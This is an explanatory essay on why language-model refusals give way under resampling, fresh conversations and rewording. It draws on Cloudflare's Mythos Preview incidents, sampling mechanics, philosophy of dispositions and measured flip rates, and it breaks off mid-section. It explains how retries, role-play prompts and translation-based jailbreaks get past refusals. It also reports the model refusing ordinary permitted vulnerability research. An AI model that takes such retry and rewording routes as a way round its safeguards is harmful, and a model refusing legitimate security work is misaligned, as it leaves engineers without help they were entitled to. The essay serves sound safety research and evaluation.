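# What context resets and rephrasing reveal about the robustness of model refusals

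## Refusals, fresh conversations and reworded requests

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chat assistants like Claude and ChatGPT, to refuse some requests, such as requests for instructions for building a weapon or code for breaking into someone else's computer. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to do what the user asked; the opposite is compliance. A user who repeats the request in a new conversation, or rewords it, sometimes gets the help that the model withheld a minute earlier. These reversals matter to developers who rely on refusals to prevent harm, and to researchers who want to know whether refusals reflect anything stable in the model.

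Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes several reversals from ordinary professional work. Cloudflare runs a network that protects millions of internet applications from attack. In spring 2026, it used Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to look for security flaws in more than fifty of its own code repositories. Anthropic had limited the model to selected partners because of its skill at hacking, and Cloudflare's version lacked the additional safeguards of publicly available models.

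On one project the model refused to do vulnerability research, the search for flaws that an attacker could use. It later agreed to examine that very code for flaws once something in the project's environment had changed, though the change had no bearing on the task. In another codebase it found and confirmed several serious memory bugs, then refused to write an exploit to demonstrate them. It gave a different answer when the same request was framed differently. Cloudflare adds that even identical requests could have different outcomes from one run to the next. The model probably didn't refuse for lack of skill, since elsewhere in the project it wrote, compiled and ran code of this kind to prove that its findings were real.

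Cloudflare concluded that the refusals are real but too inconsistent to serve as a complete safety boundary, and that any comparably capable model on general release needs further safeguards. The incidents support that conclusion, because a boundary that sometimes fails on a second try is not complete. They provide little evidence of how often refusals flip (a flip is a change between refusing and complying across replies to the same or an equivalent request). Cloudflare doesn't report how many requests it made, what share were refused or how many reruns it did, so its report can't substitute for the flip rates that researchers have measured on fixed sets of requests. People also retry refusals far more often than answers they were happy with, so most anecdotes describe a refusal changing to compliance.

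A refusal can also come from a classifier, a separate program that many services use to scan exchanges and stop them when it detects prohibited content. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page for software developers, distinguishes a classifier's refusal, which arrives with a special label, from one that the model writes as ordinary text. In the system card for Mythos Preview, its report on tests of the model, Anthropic explains that classifiers monitored the partners' exchanges but did not block them. The refusals at Cloudflare therefore very probably came from the model.

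The system card also sorts security work by risk. It classes vulnerability detection as "dual use", with frequent benign uses, and exploit development as "high risk dual use". A model that finds bugs but refuses to develop an exploit is therefore stopping near a line that Anthropic also draws. Its refusal to do plain vulnerability research is harder to explain this way. In its own adversarial tests, Anthropic found that misuse succeeded less than half as often as with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, with no rise in over-refusal, meaning refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Both companies' findings can be true, because an average over many requests can hold steady even if the model sometimes refuses and sometimes accepts the same request.

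### How a model draws a reply

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and averages about 3.5 characters of English for Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software around the model draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply.

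The temperature setting controls how random each draw is. If a token has probability *p* at temperature 1, its probability at temperature *T* is *p* to the power 1/*T*, divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. Suppose the reply to a borderline request can begin only with "Sorry" or "Sure", which have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the probability of "Sorry" rises to about 0.84, and at temperature 2 it falls to about 0.60. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "Sorry" approaches 1.

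Each sampled token then becomes part of the text on which the next one depends. A reply that starts with "Sorry" will most likely continue as a refusal, while "Sure" makes a helpful answer far more likely. A small chance difference at the start can therefore lead to a refusal in one run and a helpful answer in another, even though the request is the same. The refusal probability for a given context is the share of replies that would be refusals if someone sent exactly that context very many times. It may be close to 1 for a flagrantly harmful request and close to 0 for a cake recipe. For requests between these extremes, sending the same context again can easily reverse the outcome.

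Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even with the temperature set to zero. Small rounding differences between runs can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and everything after that token may then differ. According to Anthropic's migration guide, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models reject any temperature other than the default, so outside testers cannot set it to zero on those models.

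Many newer models write out reasoning before they answer, which adds another source of randomness. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, developers can no longer switch this reasoning off on that model. The software samples the reasoning token by token, as it does the reply, so the model may consider different things in two runs before replying. In one it may focus on the damage an exploit could do, and in the other on the fact that the code belongs to the person asking. Reasoning could equally make the outcome more consistent, if most lines of thought lead to the same decision, and only repeated runs can show which effect it has.

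### How training produces refusals

The tendency to refuse comes from training, not from the drawing procedure. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute its probabilities. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. A model at this stage continues documents and is not especially good at answering questions or following instructions. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it on more data, such as examples of an assistant at work.

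A common next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank two or more replies to the same prompt, and training shifts the model towards replies like the ones they ranked higher. When raters prefer a polite refusal to a working recipe for poison, training makes the tokens of a refusal more probable after that prompt and perhaps after similar prompts. The *Glossary* states the general aim that a model asked to help with a dangerous or unethical act should politely refuse and explain why.

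This process adjusts probabilities across an enormous range of possible texts using a limited number of examples, and it need not produce a written rule that the model looks up. The developer hopes that the adjustment follows the harm in a request and not some incidental feature of the examples. Cloudflare calls the refusals it met "organic" and "emergent", which better describes a tendency spread through the weights than a filter with a fixed threshold.

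### What the context holds

A model's reply depends on its weights, its settings and the context, which is all the text the model reads before replying. The context includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator of a service places ahead of the conversation), the earlier turns, any files and the latest message. Claude Opus 5 accepts a million tokens of context, or roughly three million characters.

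A model without a memory feature has access only to the text sent with each request. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide to the interface through which other companies' software reaches Claude, calls that interface stateless, meaning that a program sends the full conversation history with every request. The user experiences one continuing exchange, but the model processes the growing transcript afresh for each reply. A developer can delete earlier replies from the transcript or add ones that Claude never wrote. An earlier refusal affects the next reply only if its text is still there.

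A model that refuses a request in one conversation and complies in a new one therefore has only the new conversation's text to work from, so it is not going back on its word as a person would be. A person who says no on Monday and yes on Tuesday remembers the refusal and may owe an explanation. Memory cannot make the model's two answers consistent, though it is a fair question whether the same considerations should lead it to the same answer anyway.

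Starting again does not always empty the context, however. According to Anthropic's help pages, a command in its coding tool, Claude Code, clears the chat history, but a file of project notes carries over. Some of the context can also disappear without a restart. When a long session approaches the context limit, Claude Code replaces older material with a summary, and Cloudflare observed that such compaction can discard earlier findings. The text of an earlier refusal, or the reason for it, could be lost in the same way.

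Context also includes more than what the user types. In Claude Code, it holds every message, every file the model reads and the output of every command it runs, according to Anthropic's guide to the tool. Cloudflare's system likewise had agents (models that take actions with software tools) read repositories and run code. A change to a project's environment may therefore alter a directory listing, configuration file or error message that the model reads. Cloudflare's engineers judged their change unrelated to the task, and a security researcher would surely agree, but it may still have altered the text from which the model computed its reply.

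### Resampling, resets and rewording

"Trying again" can mean several things. Resampling means sending the same context again to get a new reply. A reset means starting a new conversation, without the earlier turns in the context. Rewording means changing the text of a request but not what it asks for.

Repeating a refused question in the same conversation is not resampling, because the context now contains the question, the refusal and the question again. If the refusal came in reply to the first message, pasting the same words into a new conversation recreates the original context, provided nothing else has changed, so the reset amounts to a resample. If the refusal came after twenty turns of discussion about breaking into networks, the reset removes that discussion, and the request may look quite different without it.

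Everyday advice combines these operations. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code recommends that a user who has corrected the model more than twice on the same issue clear the session and start again with a more specific prompt. After a classifier's refusal, Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered it, or to clear the whole history. It also warns that resending a request refused by a classifier to the same model usually brings another refusal, though this may not hold for refusals that the model writes itself. This advice is sensible for getting work done, but someone who clears the history, improves the wording and draws a fresh reply cannot tell which change mattered.

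Cloudflare's first incident has the same difficulty. The request and the code stayed the same while something in the environment changed, so rewording doesn't explain the different result. The second attempt may have run in a new session, which would make it a reset, and it certainly involved a new random sample. If the change had no effect and the refusal probability was 0.6 both times, a refusal followed by compliance would still occur in 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%, of such pairs of attempts. Showing that the environment made the difference would require running the request many times in each version and comparing the refusal rates.

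Cloudflare calls tasks like the exploit request "semantically equivalent" but does not describe how the two versions differed. "Framed differently" might mean that an engineer swapped one phrase for another with the same meaning, which should not change the model's answer. It might also mean that the new version explained who owned the code and what would happen to the exploit afterwards, in which case the model could be right to change its answer.

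A cleaner test would start by resampling the original context many times to estimate its refusal probability. The tester would then change one thing at a time, either removing the earlier turns or rewording the final message, and sample each version many times. Every reset or rewording also draws a new response, so without the original estimate the tester couldn't tell whether a different result came from the change or from chance.

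### Refusing a task and disputing a claim

Models also reverse themselves on matters of fact. An assistant may tell a user that a calculation is wrong, then accept the same calculation in a new conversation. The first response is not a refusal, since the model withheld no help. The *Glossary* treats declining to assist with a dangerous act as part of being harmless, and giving accurate information as part of a separate aim, being honest.

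Cloudflare's work involved both judging whether bugs were real and deciding whether to write exploits. Its system asked one agent whether a piece of code contained a bug and had a second agent try to disprove the finding. If a model calls the same bug real in one run and imaginary in the next, at least one answer is false, and an engineer can often find out which by running the code. There is no such check for the decision to write an exploit, because two careful people could know every fact about the request and still disagree about whether to help. A model that agrees in one run and refuses in another has therefore not necessarily made a factual mistake.

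Many refusals contain a bit of each. A model may decline to write an exploit because the code seems to belong to someone else, a factual claim that would have been false in Cloudflare's case. The model would then have good reason to change its answer if it were shown proof of ownership, but not if it were only asked again.

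## What a vanished refusal could mean

When a model refuses a request and then helps on a later try, there are at least four possible explanations. Each predicts different results for further tries.

The model may have a stable value but occasionally fail to act on it. A stable value is a lasting disposition to act on a consideration, such as avoiding harm, wherever that consideration applies. Suppose a user asks for a five-star review of a café they have never visited. A model disposed not to help people deceive others refuses 99 times in 100, however the user words the request. In the remaining case, random sampling happens to select "Sure" as the first word, and the model goes on to write a glowing review.

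The request may instead be a close call, with nearly balanced reasons to refuse and to help. For example, a manager might ask for a reference letter that leaves out a former employee's habit of arriving late. The next employer might want to know, but references usually focus on strengths, and punctuality may not matter in the new job. A thoughtful person could go either way, and so could a model that gives each reason the same weight every time.

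In a recognition failure, the model does not detect that a request is harmful, but would refuse if it did. For example, a student pastes in ten "practice problems" that are really a take-home exam, and the model solves them. The model would have declined if the student had included the exam's title page.

Lastly, the refusal may have depended on a shallow feature of the text, such as a keyword or sentence form, that triggers refusal but is irrelevant to whether the model should refuse. A model might refuse to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program but explain how to "stop" one, even though both questions are about the same harmless operation.

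One model can show all four. It might have a firm disposition against writing fake reviews and also overreact to the word "kill", so an explanation that fits one vanished refusal may not fit the next.

### The sceptical argument

Someone who doubts that models have values at all could argue as follows:

1. The two requests are the same.
2. A value that favours refusing one of them favours refusing the other.
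3. Anyone who holds the value acts on it nearly every time.
4. The model refused one request and complied with the other.
5. So the model lacks the value.

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) reason similarly about people. Nobody minds if a diner orders pasta one day and pizza the next, but a person who condemns capital punishment one day and accepts it the next, having learned nothing new, seems inconsistent. If moral values structure people's judgments, they argue, people should at least judge exactly the same case the same way twice. They treat instability as evidence against stable values. This is a more cautious claim than the five-step argument above, which is supposed to work from a single pair of replies and needs every premise.

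### Whether the requests are the same

Resending exactly the same context repeats the same request, but rewording it can give the model different evidence about the person asking. The same technique answers both "How do I get into a locked car?" and "I've locked my keys in my car, how do I get in?", but the second is more typical of car owners than of thieves. A model that helps more readily with the second may be acting on a value against helping thieves.

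Psychologists have had this debate about people. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. Of 152 people, 72% preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Another 155 people read the same options described in terms of deaths, and only 22% chose the certain outcome, in which 400 people would die. Tversky and Kahneman considered the two problems effectively identical and the reversal a failure of rational choice.

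Their figures don't show how many individuals would have reversed themselves, because different people read each version. If the two groups were alike, the share who would choose differently under the two wordings could be anything from 50% to 94%. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that comparing separate groups cannot accurately estimate such effects, and they tested the same people on both wordings. Likewise, refusal rates on two separate collections of requests don't show how often a model would reverse itself on any one request.

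Other psychologists doubt that these reversals are always irrational. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects*, point out that two logically equivalent descriptions can convey different information, because speakers tend to mention what stands out to them. Someone who quotes a research team's success rate probably thinks better of the team than someone who quotes its failure rate, even though each number can be worked out from the other. A listener who rates the "successful" team more highly may therefore be making a reasonable inference. Sher and McKenzie make this case for descriptions of a single attribute, and leave open whether it extends to choices between risks, like the disease problem.

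Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of inference directly in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*. The sentence "Girls are just as good as boys at math" states that the groups are equal but implies that boys set the standard. In their first experiment, 597 adults read a report containing sentences like this, with either girls or boys as the implied standard, and then chose which group was naturally better at maths. People who chose the implied standard averaged 80% on a separate test of spotting such implications, compared with 70% for everyone else. The gap is modest and correlational, but it fits the idea that readers were responding to information in the wording. The effect was weaker among people who named those sentences as an influence on their answer, so some readers may have noticed the implication and discounted it.

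A model also has good reason to discount some wording, because a thief can write "my car". How much an innocent explanation should change the reply depends on how much more often honest people give it than dishonest people do, and on how much harm believing a liar could do.

The sceptic can avoid this problem by testing changes that carry no evidence about intent, such as a spelling mistake or "begin" in place of "start". The two requests are then the same in every respect that should matter. A refusal that regularly disappears after such a change therefore supports the sceptical argument much better than one that disappears after a new story about who is asking and why.

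### When a value favours refusal but does not decide it

A value can favour refusing both requests without deciding the response to either, because other considerations also count. In a simple sketch, the model refuses whenever *d* + *e* is greater than zero. Here *d* is the strength of the reasons to refuse minus the strength of the reasons to help, and *e* is a random amount representing chance in sampling, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

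The model refuses the clear request, with *d* at 2.33, 99% of the time, and the borderline one, with *d* at 0.52, 70% of the time. If an innocuous change of wording lowers *d* by 0.3, refusals fall to about 98% for the clear request and about 59% for the borderline one. The model gives each reason the same weight under both wordings, so a reversal on the borderline request is mainly evidence that the request was borderline. Real models may not compute anything like this sum, but the sketch shows that a model may not refuse even when the value favours refusing.

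People's moral choices follow a similar pattern. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared repeatedly, with the details rearranged to make the repetition harder to notice.

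In the larger of two experiments, with 52 participants in the analysis, people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed about a pair, but only 86% to 88% of the time when opinion was divided. Haste doesn't seem to explain the difference, since people took longer over answers that differed from their usual one. Complexity doesn't seem to either, because one of the easy pairs differed in all five features, as did the three hard ones.

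Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each participant gave to features such as years of life gained, then used the weights to score the patients. On the divisive pairs, choices were less stable when the two scores were closer, with a correlation of 0.43 between stability and the gap in scores. Some of that correlation may be an artifact of the method, because they estimated the weights partly from the same answers whose stability they were trying to explain. The large contrast between easy and hard pairs doesn't depend on those estimates.

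Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found more instability in dilemmas where causing one death would save five people. They asked 288 people to judge six of these dilemmas twice, about a week apart. On average, 14% of verdicts switched sides, with a range of 8% to 20% across the dilemmas, and just over half the participants switched on at least one. New reasons explain few of the changes. Less than a fifth of the changes came from participants who reported changing their minds after thinking or talking about the dilemmas, and people who had changed once were more likely to change again in a third round.

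If a single unexplained reversal showed that someone lacks a value, more than half of these people would lack whatever value lay behind at least one of their verdicts. Some philosophers might accept that, but most people would sooner conclude that the participants cared both about not killing and about saving lives, and that the dilemmas set these concerns against each other. Someone who argues that models have values can explain a model's reversals the same way, but only when there are serious reasons both for and against the request, which isn't true of flagrantly harmful requests.

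### A person whose memory is wiped

A single compliance doesn't show that a model lacks a value, because the sceptic's premise that a model with the value acts on it nearly every time allows for exceptions. Compliance is evidence against the value only if it is more likely without the value than with it, and how much more likely depends on how many times someone asked.

Imagine an archivist who won't let readers take rare books home. A visitor asks to borrow one and is refused, and the archivist then completely forgets the conversation. The visitor comes back 10,000 times, sometimes late on a Friday, sometimes citing a sick relative or carrying a forged letter from the director, and remembers how every visit went.

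If the archivist refuses with probability 0.999 on each visit, the visitor should expect to get about ten books in 10,000 visits. The chance of getting none is about 1 in 22,000 (0.999^10,000). Even if the probability of refusal is 0.9999, the visitor has a 63% chance of getting at least one book. For an even chance of never giving way, the archivist would have to slip less than about once in 14,000 visits. Few people are that reliable at anything, but most of us would still say that an archivist who refused 9,990 times out of 10,000 cares about the books.

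The memory loss also removes something that helps people stay consistent. An archivist who remembered the earlier visits would grow suspicious by the third, because a person who returns with a new story after each refusal is probably lying. *Fallible but improvable* (2026), a study of inconsistent moral verdicts, found that people judge equivalent cases more consistently when they can evaluate them again. A model loses that chance at each reset, while the person asking keeps a full record and can report only the attempt that worked.

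Suppose, however, that the forged letter works 95 times in 100. The archivist's overall record might still look excellent, because most visits didn't involve the letter. But failing this consistently is a reliable exception rather than a slip, and it needs a different explanation.

### Dispositions that something blocks

Philosophers who study dispositions, such as the fragility of glass, have long debated exceptions of this kind. On the simplest analysis, an object is disposed to break when struck if and only if striking it would break it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) reviews the standard counterexamples. A glass wrapped in packing material won't break when struck, but it seems just as fragile as before. The packing masks the disposition, blocking its effect without removing it. A "fink" removes the disposition at the moment of testing, like a device that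 cuts the power to a live wire whenever someone is about to touch it.

A long role-play prompt that gets a model to write the fake café review might be a mask, which stops the model from refusing but leaves its disposition to refuse intact. It isn't a fink, which would remove the disposition itself, because nothing in a conversation alters the model's weights, and the same model will refuse again once the role-play text is gone.

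The sceptic has two replies. Some philosophers hold that the wrapped glass is disposed to break only when struck without packing. The model would likewise be disposed to refuse only when there is no role-play, which is a much less impressive property. Handfield and Bird raise a deeper problem in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, which concerns what it is for a person to follow a rule. They argue that masking can't explain all of an agent's failures to follow a rule, because some of the interfering tendencies are lasting and internal to the agent. A model's readiness to go along with role-play is also lasting and internal, since it comes from the same weights as the tendency to refuse.

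Philosophers still disagree about whether a mask, which stops a disposition from showing without removing it, can be internal to the thing that has the disposition. The dispute matters less for predicting behaviour, because both sides expect the model to refuse without the role-play and comply when it is present. They disagree about whether the model has a value that is sometimes outweighed or a narrower disposition that never covered role-play. Evidence that a model still represents a request as harmful when it complies would favour the first description.

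The encyclopedia entry also covers the opposite case, in which something behaves as if it had a disposition it lacks. David Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish within earshot of a man who hates styrofoam and will tear the dish apart if he hears someone strike it. So the dish would break if struck, even though it isn't fragile.

A similar case is a keyword filter that blocks every message containing the word "bomb". It will do so 10,000 times out of 10,000, but it also blocks a recipe for bath bombs and lets through a request for explosives that avoids the word. The filter is more reliable than the archivist, yet it has no values. Lewis suggested that a fragile thing must break by the right kind of process. Similarly, a refusal that expresses a value must come about because of the harm in the request. Sending the same words again can't test for that, so a tester has to vary the wording and the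 harm one at a time.

### Character and circumstances

"Nearly every time" also leaves open which occasions count. The philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman give an account of dispositions that requires an object to respond in a suitable proportion of possible cases. On this account, a glass can be fragile even if packing would keep it from breaking in some of them. It is hard to decide which cases to include and how to weigh them, and the same is true for refusals. A model might refuse 99% of the wordings that ordinary users choose and half of those that a determined attacker would choose, and neither figure is the single correct measure of how reliably it refuses.

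The philosopher John Doris distinguishes stable character traits from consistent ones, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) explains. A trait is stable if a person shows it repeatedly in similar situations, and consistent if they show it across very different ones. Someone who always eats moderately at restaurants has a stable trait, but consistent temperance would also cover drinking, eating at home and much else. For a model, resampling tests stability and rewording tests consistency. According to the sceptical argument, a model that fails either test lacks the value.

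Doris and Gilbert Harman accept that people have stable traits, but argue that most people lack consistent ones. In *Character and Consistency*, Doris contends that human behaviour is so sensitive to situations that explaining it by traits very often fails. In one experiment behind this view, participants heard a crash and a woman's cries of pain from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70% tried to help, compared with 7% of those beside a stranger who didn't react. In another, finding a coin in a phone booth raised the share of people who helped a stranger pick up papers from 4% to 88%, though later researchers had trouble replicating this.

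Harman and Doris are troubled by how trivial the influences are. A compassionate person's help shouldn't depend on finding a coin. By the same standard, a refusal that depends on whether the request ends with a question mark weakens the claim that a model has a value more than a refusal that depends on who owns the car.

Critics have given answers that also apply to models. Some argue that the participants had compassion but that a competing virtue, such as trust in other people's reactions, outweighed it. Others doubt that laboratory scenes reveal much about ordinary life. In 219 security-camera recordings of public aggression in three countries, at least one bystander stepped in 91% of the time, although an average of 16 bystanders were present. Similarly, a model's behaviour under prompts designed to defeat it may not represent its behaviour with ordinary users, although it is important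 for security.

The psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda describe personality as a pattern of if-then relations that persists even as behaviour changes with the situation. One child at a summer camp might reliably become aggressive when other children tease him, while another does so only when an adult warns him. A model's refusals could also form a perfectly stable pattern of this kind. Whether that pattern counts as a value would depend on its conditions. Refusing when a review would deceive customers is a plausible candidate, but refusing whenever a message contains the word "kill" is not.

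### Whether one model gave both answers

The remaining premise, that the model refused one request and complied with the other, seems only to report what happened, but it can also suggest that the model had a position and then abandoned it. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) give a reason to doubt this in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They consider 20 questions, a game in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. They argue that a chatbot playing the first part makes up each answer to fit the answers so far, rather than choosing an object and keeping to it.

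If the human gives up, asks what the object was, and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. This couldn't happen if it had settled on one object at the start. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a web application that uses a shortened version of the guessing game to teach students about this behaviour.

Shanahan and colleagues extend the point from objects to characters. In their account, a chatbot maintains a range of characters that fit the conversation, and the range narrows as the text grows. A refusal and a compliance drawn from the same context may then belong to two different characters. The researchers argue that the underlying model has no authentic voice of its own, so neither the compliance nor the refusal would reveal its true nature. However, they focus on models before the training that produces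 most refusals, and that training could narrow the range a great deal.

In the game, earlier answers also limit how much replies can vary. If they established that the object is alive and smaller than a shoebox, a competent player may name a mouse in one regenerated reply and a beetle in the next, but shouldn't name a piano. Similarly, training could make almost every possible reply a refusal while leaving the wording and reasons open. A stable value would show up across the whole range of possible replies, and a single reply is only one sample from that range.

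The authors point out that the game is easily fixed by having the chatbot record its object in a hidden note. Models that reason before answering can write such notes, but a reset removes them, along with any decision they record.

### What ten tries can separate

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a few retries can reveal. Suppose the model refuses with probability 0.99 if it has a stable value and 0.7 if the request is a close call. If the refusal depends on a shallow feature, suppose the probability is 0.95 with the feature present and 0.1 with it removed. If the model refuses with probability *r*, the chance of exactly one compliance in ten independent tries is 10 × (1 − *r*) × *r*⁹, and the chance of exactly nine is 10 × (1 − *r*)⁹ × *r*.

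| Reading | One compliance in ten identical tries | Nine compliances in ten after removing the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Stable value | 0.09 | about 0.00000000000000001 |
| Close call | 0.12 | 0.0001 |
| Shallow feature | 0.32 | 0.39 |

The identical tries barely distinguish the readings. Someone who started with all three equally likely would end at 17% for the stable value, 23% for the close call and 60% for the shallow feature. The shallow feature has even that small lead only because it is assumed to trigger refusal 95% of the time rather than 99%. At 99%, no number of identical tries could distinguish it from a stable value.

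If the model complies in nine of ten trials after the feature is removed, this is about 2,800 times as likely under the shallow-feature reading as under the close-call reading, and it practically rules out the stable value. This assumes the new wording adds no evidence about intent, since such evidence might rightly lead a model with a stable value to comply.

The odds are different for the usual anecdote, in which one refusal is followed by one compliance. Its probability is *r* × (1 − *r*), or about 0.01 for the stable value, 0.21 for the close call and 0.05 for the shallow feature. If the anecdote came from a random sample, it would favour the close call over the stable value by about 20 to 1. But such anecdotes are a skewed sample, because even a model that slips once in a hundred tries will produce many of them across millions of conversations.

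The table omits recognition failure because it can produce the same numbers as a shallow feature. If the new wording hides the harm, a model whose refusals depend on the harm will also comply nine times in ten. A tester can distinguish the two by keeping the new wording and adding a plain statement of the harm, such as that the "practice problems" are an exam due tomorrow. A model that had failed to recognise the harm should now refuse, while one that was reacting to a keyword should keep complying until the keyword returns.

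## The same request in the same words

Resampling measures how often a refusal gives way by chance alone, before anyone changes the request or its context.

### How small chances add up

Suppose a model complies with a request with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent. It refuses all *K* tries with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*, so the chance that it complies at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* = 0.01, that chance is about 60% for 90 tries and about 98% for 400, even though the chance on each try stays at 1%.

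Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, use this example to explain why the results of testing jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, depend so heavily on the number of attempts. They warn that the formula holds for a single request with a fixed *p*, and that using an average *p* for many requests will generally give the wrong answer. A model that never complies with half of a set of requests, and complies with each of the others 2% of the time, still has an average *p* of 1%. But after 90 tries at each request, it will have complied at least once with only about 42% of them, and more tries can never raise that figure above 50%.

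*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses a separate probability for each test query and treats the highest as a measure of how close a model is to producing an undesired behaviour. This makes sense for a service with millions of users, where the few requests whose refusals flip most easily can account for most of the failures.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, calculates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure probability by the number of requests. A service that receives 100,000 requests with *p* = 0.01 should therefore expect about 1,000 compliances. Broadwater cautions that replies from a live service may not be fully independent, since they share servers and other conditions. Dependence would not change the expected total, but estimates that assume independence would understate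 the uncertainty around it.

### Flip rates in four open models

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measures how often models change their answer to an identical harmful request. Larsen revised several of the figures in October 2026. The study covers four models that anyone can download: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, or weights.

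Each model received 876 harmful requests 20 times, once for every combination of four temperatures from 0 to 1.0 and five random seeds. A seed is the number from which software generates its random draws. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got replies with more than one label.

That count treats a single odd reply in 20 the same as an even split. Larsen's stability index distinguishes them by measuring the share of a request's 20 replies that have the most common label, so 20 refusals give an index of 1, and 19 refusals with one compliance give 0.95. In one of Larsen's examples, a request for copyrighted text drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 compliances, for an index of 0.55. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8, which was true of 7% to 12% of requests,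 depending on the model. A high index doesn't mean a model is safe, because 20 compliances would also score 1.

Many of the flips involved partial answers. The average flip rate for the four models was 24.9% with three labels. It fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial answers as compliance, and to 11.4% when Larsen counted them as refusals. About one request in nine sometimes got full compliance and sometimes got a partial answer or a refusal.

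Among the five replies at each temperature, the average flip rate rose with temperature, from 7.8% at zero to 19.4% at 1.0. These figures come closer to measuring the effect of resampling alone than the 18% to 28% range, which also includes differences between temperatures.

Broadwater found a smaller effect in a test of four models on about 90 prompts. Between temperatures of 0 and 0.8, the failure rate barely changed for GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N, and fell from about 8% to about 3% for GPT-OSS-20B. But Broadwater counted gibberish as a failure, and 6.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's replies at temperature zero were gibberish. Most of its failures at that temperature were therefore not compliance, so the drop at higher temperatures is poor evidence about refusals.

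### Which requests flip

The average flip rate obscures a large difference between subjects. In Larsen's revised results, mean stability was 0.568 for copyright requests and 0.990 for requests about self-harm. On average, about 43 in 100 replies to a copyright request differed from the most common kind of reply, compared with 1 in 100 for self-harm. The index doesn't show whether the consistent replies about self-harm were refusals, though the models refused most requests in the set.

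Copyright requests are plausibly borderline. Quoting two lines of a song is usually harmless, but reproducing the whole song may not be, so a model can reasonably refuse, quote a little or give a summary. The three labels count these as different decisions. Hardly anyone would consider a request to encourage self-harm borderline, and the models were consistent on those requests. If the models' refusals were generally weak, their decisions would have flipped on both subjects.

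Larsen suggests that copyright is an ambiguous category in the models' safety training. If some training examples reward a refusal and others a helpful answer, the model could end up refusing only some of the time without weighing any reasons. Resampling can't show whether the model weighs reasons or was trained on conflicting examples, because both explanations predict an intermediate refusal probability.

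In the original version of the study, Larsen found that requests containing words such as "bomb" or "kill" were slightly more stable, with a correlation of 0.18. The words themselves may have triggered steady refusals, or the requests containing them may have been more plainly harmful.

### Flips at temperature zero

At temperature zero, where a model's replies should barely vary, between 5% and 12% of requests still flipped, depending on the model.

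Part of the explanation is that the replies weren't always identical. Larsen found that Llama 3.1 gave exactly the same reply all five times for 73.4% of requests, while Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%. The rounding differences described earlier probably caused this variation. If a rounding difference changes whether a model refuses, the model must have been very close to the boundary between refusing and complying at some point in the reply.

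The judge caused other flips. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests, but for 9 of those requests the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled the replies inconsistently. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature zero therefore came from the judge. For Llama 3.1, the judge was inconsistent on only 1 of 643 such requests. Larsen had left the judge at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably contributed to the inconsistency.

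Nine is a minimum, because the check only works when all five replies match exactly. If the judge was inconsistent equally often on the rest of Qwen 2.5's 876 requests, it would account for about 51 of the 81 flips. The true figure could be higher or lower, since replies that never vary may be unusually easy or hard to label.

Larsen also repeated the analysis using only the replies that two judges had labelled the same way. The flip rate for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, across all temperatures, fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Some of the removed flips were probably real, because a reply that the judges disagree on may be a borderline one that the model produces only some of the time. Judge error accounts for some of the measured instability, but probably not all of it.

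### What automated judges get wrong

Researchers use automated judges because reading 70,000 replies by hand is impractical. The crudest method is keyword matching, which counts a reply as compliance unless it contains a phrase such as "I cannot". In one test, Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translated the replies back. Keyword matching counted 96.0% of these attacks as successes, compared with 2.7% for a language model that scored how specific and convincing the replies were. When the researchers read 50 of one model's replies, 31 had only translated the request into English.

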